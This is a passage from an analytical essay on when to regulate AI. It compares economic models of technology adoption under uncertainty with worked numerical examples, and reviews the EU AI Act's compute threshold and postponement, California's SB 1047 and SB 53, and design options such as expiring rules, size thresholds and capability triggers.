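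Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. If harm that starts in the first of two periods continues in the second whatever the government does, the loss from waiting is 6 units even at a 10% risk. The loss under the expiring rule is 5.5, so the rule is better again. Some choices that critics of regulation favour are also irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models while preparing to change course if AI developed differently from what they expect. A government can change its policy on future releases, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

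### How people learn about the danger

In the example, the government learns the truth after the first period whatever it does, which may be unrealistic. If the rule stops people from using the technology and nobody learns anything, the government is just as uncertain in the second period and has to renew the rule. At a 30% risk, the expected loss from the expiring rule then rises from 6.5 to 10, hardly better than waiting. Economists have modeled this problem, and their advice depends largely on how they think people learn.

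Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning simply takes time. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread through many sectors of the economy, but it may cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident. If μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous and λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would show itself, then

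μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

With a starting probability of 20% and λ at 0.05, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back after a disaster. In their numerical example η is 50%, and the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for more delay because it also makes the damage grow faster. Private companies adopt too early, since they bear only part of the damage.

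This result depends on irreversibility. If η were zero, each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The example also assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which alone is a reason to delay. If the new technology were 50% more productive from the start, the model would reach full adoption after about 29 years at the lower growth rate, instead of a little over 40.

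Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his model, harms come to light only when people use AI, and wider use reveals them more reliably. If b is the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, d is the damage if AI is harmful, μ is the probability of harm and δ is the weight on the second period, adopting fully in the first period is worth

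b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term reflects that the planner keeps using AI only if it turned out to be harmless. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile if the risk μ is below 49%, compared with 33% if the planner couldn't learn. Caution is therefore a mistake when μ is between 33% and 49%, because using AI in the first period shows the planner whether it is harmful.

If adoption is irreversible, however, full adoption is best only when μ is below 21%, using the same numbers. At 30%, the planner should adopt at about 59% of full scale, which gives a good chance of noticing a problem without committing everyone to it. (These figures are calculated from the payoff equations in the January 2024 draft, because two of its formulas do not follow from those equations.) Gans had in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which society would survive and could learn from.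 His argument for faster adoption does not apply to a harm that leaves nobody able to correct it.

Which of these two models applies depends partly on how well capability evaluations detect dangers. Gans's argument for using AI in order to learn is weaker if evaluators can find a danger before release, because people can then learn without exposing the public, and stronger if tests miss dangers that show up only in ordinary use.

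*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It models a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, because it gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The paper proves that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A regulator might, for instance, allow a new kind of AI agent 100,000 users this quarter and a million next quarter if nothing serious goes wrong.

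The company may expand more slowly than the speed limit allows. Since it is more eager than society to expand, it will hold back only when it has seen bad news or expects to learn something important, and society benefits from that restraint too. Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway (the proof assumes a finite number of technology levels). The result still holds if waiting gives safety researchers time to make the technology less dangerous. An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrived at a simpler policy, which combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experiments.

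A speed limit partly answers Ball's objection because it is designed to be revised. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that scaling up can't be undone, and that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Their guarantee protects a regulator who lacks information about the company, but not one who misjudges the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate.

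### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators had to add these rules during the negotiations, or the Act would have missed a major development in AI.

The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold was soon outdated. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses times the number of text fragments it learns from. For DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The harm is limited because the Commission can designate a model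 that falls below the threshold and can change the threshold without a new Act.

The EU AI Act may also miss some accidents that have happened since. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose. It gives two further cases from 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

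The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. The Commission had asked for more time partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum, had said in March that Europeans worried they had overregulated. In Business Standard's *It will be reasonable to go slow on AI regulations*, he added that countries which "went quickly and went hard" felt they had overshot.

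Legislators delayed the main duties in the EU's AI Act before they took effect. This is good evidence that Europe set its timetable too early, but it also weakens the claim that such rules are almost impossible to undo. Legislators did not repeal the duties, however, and companies that had prepared on time had already spent money on compliance.

Nobody can yet have measured the full cost of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. In another industry, Galasso and Luo, cited by Gans, found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Legal uncertainty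 alone can evidently discourage innovation, although the fall in patents doesn't show how many useful implants patients lost.

### California's second attempt

SB 1047 had a compute threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as well as its $100 million cost threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same compute threshold, which Lawfare described as higher than any model had needed up to then. Ball says the bill's threshold was out of date before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Ball is probably referring to o1, which came out 17 days before the veto. Models of that type improve their answers by using more computing power while they work, and a training threshold does not include that computing power. Newsom also thought the bill targeted the wrong models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

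Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, supports SB 53 anyway, so the compute threshold was evidently not his only objection to the earlier bill. Mainly, he had become more confident that the danger was real. SB 53 also costs companies less and requires a state department to recommend each year whether the definitions need updating.

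Waiting appears to have done California little harm, since no AI catastrophe occurred between the veto and the day SB 53 took effect. But this is weak evidence, because even with a 30% chance that the risk was real, as in the invented example, the state would have had a 70% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

### Rules that do less damage when they are wrong

An expiry date lowers regret when the danger turns out not to exist, but a divided legislature might let a necessary rule lapse. In the two-period example with a 30% risk, the expiring rule loses its advantage over a permanent one if the chance of such a lapse is above about 47%. An expiry date therefore suits a threshold that engineers may overtake in two years, but not a long-established safety rule that nobody disputes.

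A size threshold lowers the cost of a rule by exempting smaller companies. Suppose a rule for the largest companies costs 2 units a period instead of 5 and still prevents 90% of the harm. If it expires unless renewed, its expected loss is 4.4 units at a 30% risk. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 2.8 units, which is lower than even the loss from waiting. These results depend on large companies causing most of the harm. If smaller companies caused half of it, and the government extended the rule to them only in the second period, the expected loss at a 30% risk would be 8 units, compared with 6.5 for a rule that covered every company from the start.

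Legislators also have to choose how to measure size. Ball prefers rules for companies over rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because he expects compute thresholds to become outdated. A revenue threshold is easy to check and doesn't go out of date when training methods change. But a new laboratory could raise billions from investors and build a very capable model before it had any revenue. A law could avoid this gap by also covering companies that spend heavily on research.

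Capability triggers spare companies the cost of a rule until a model shows a dangerous ability. In the example, suppose a trigger never goes off by mistake and, in 80% of cases, catches a real danger before it does harm. The expected loss at a 30% risk is then 4.5 units. The trigger does better than the expiring rule as long as it works in more than about 53% of cases. That is a modest requirement for detecting hacking skills but may be a demanding one for detecting deception. Legislators must also pass the law before the trigger goes off, or they face the same delay of a year or more that California did.

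### Does expertise lead to early rules?

The record so far gives little support to some critics' fear that a government which hires AI experts will soon want something for them to regulate. Britain set up its well-funded testing institute in 2023, yet three years later it has no law aimed at frontier models. Rules came before expertise in the European Union, which proposed its AI Act before creating an office to supervise general-purpose models, and in California, which passed SB 53 without a testing agency comparable to Britain's. These are only three cases, and politics explains much of what happened in each.

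The two-period example also shows why people who want to wait should be the most eager to build the capacity to act later. At a 30% risk, the expected loss from waiting is 10.5 units if the government can act later and 18 if it can't, so the capacity is worth 7.5 units. Even if having it always led to a needless rule in the second period when the risk turned out not to be real, the expected loss from such rules would be 3.5 units, and the capacity would still be worth having. At a 10% risk, the capacity is worth only 2.5 units, and it would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a needless rule when the risk isn't real were above about 56%.

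Ball's concern that AI interests could capture new institutions applies to expert bodies as much as to regulators, since AI companies can hire the same specialists and control access to the models. A government can reduce the pressure to make rules early by keeping testing separate from rule-making. AISI already works this way. It can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot block its release, so Parliament would still have to decide whether a new rule was justified.
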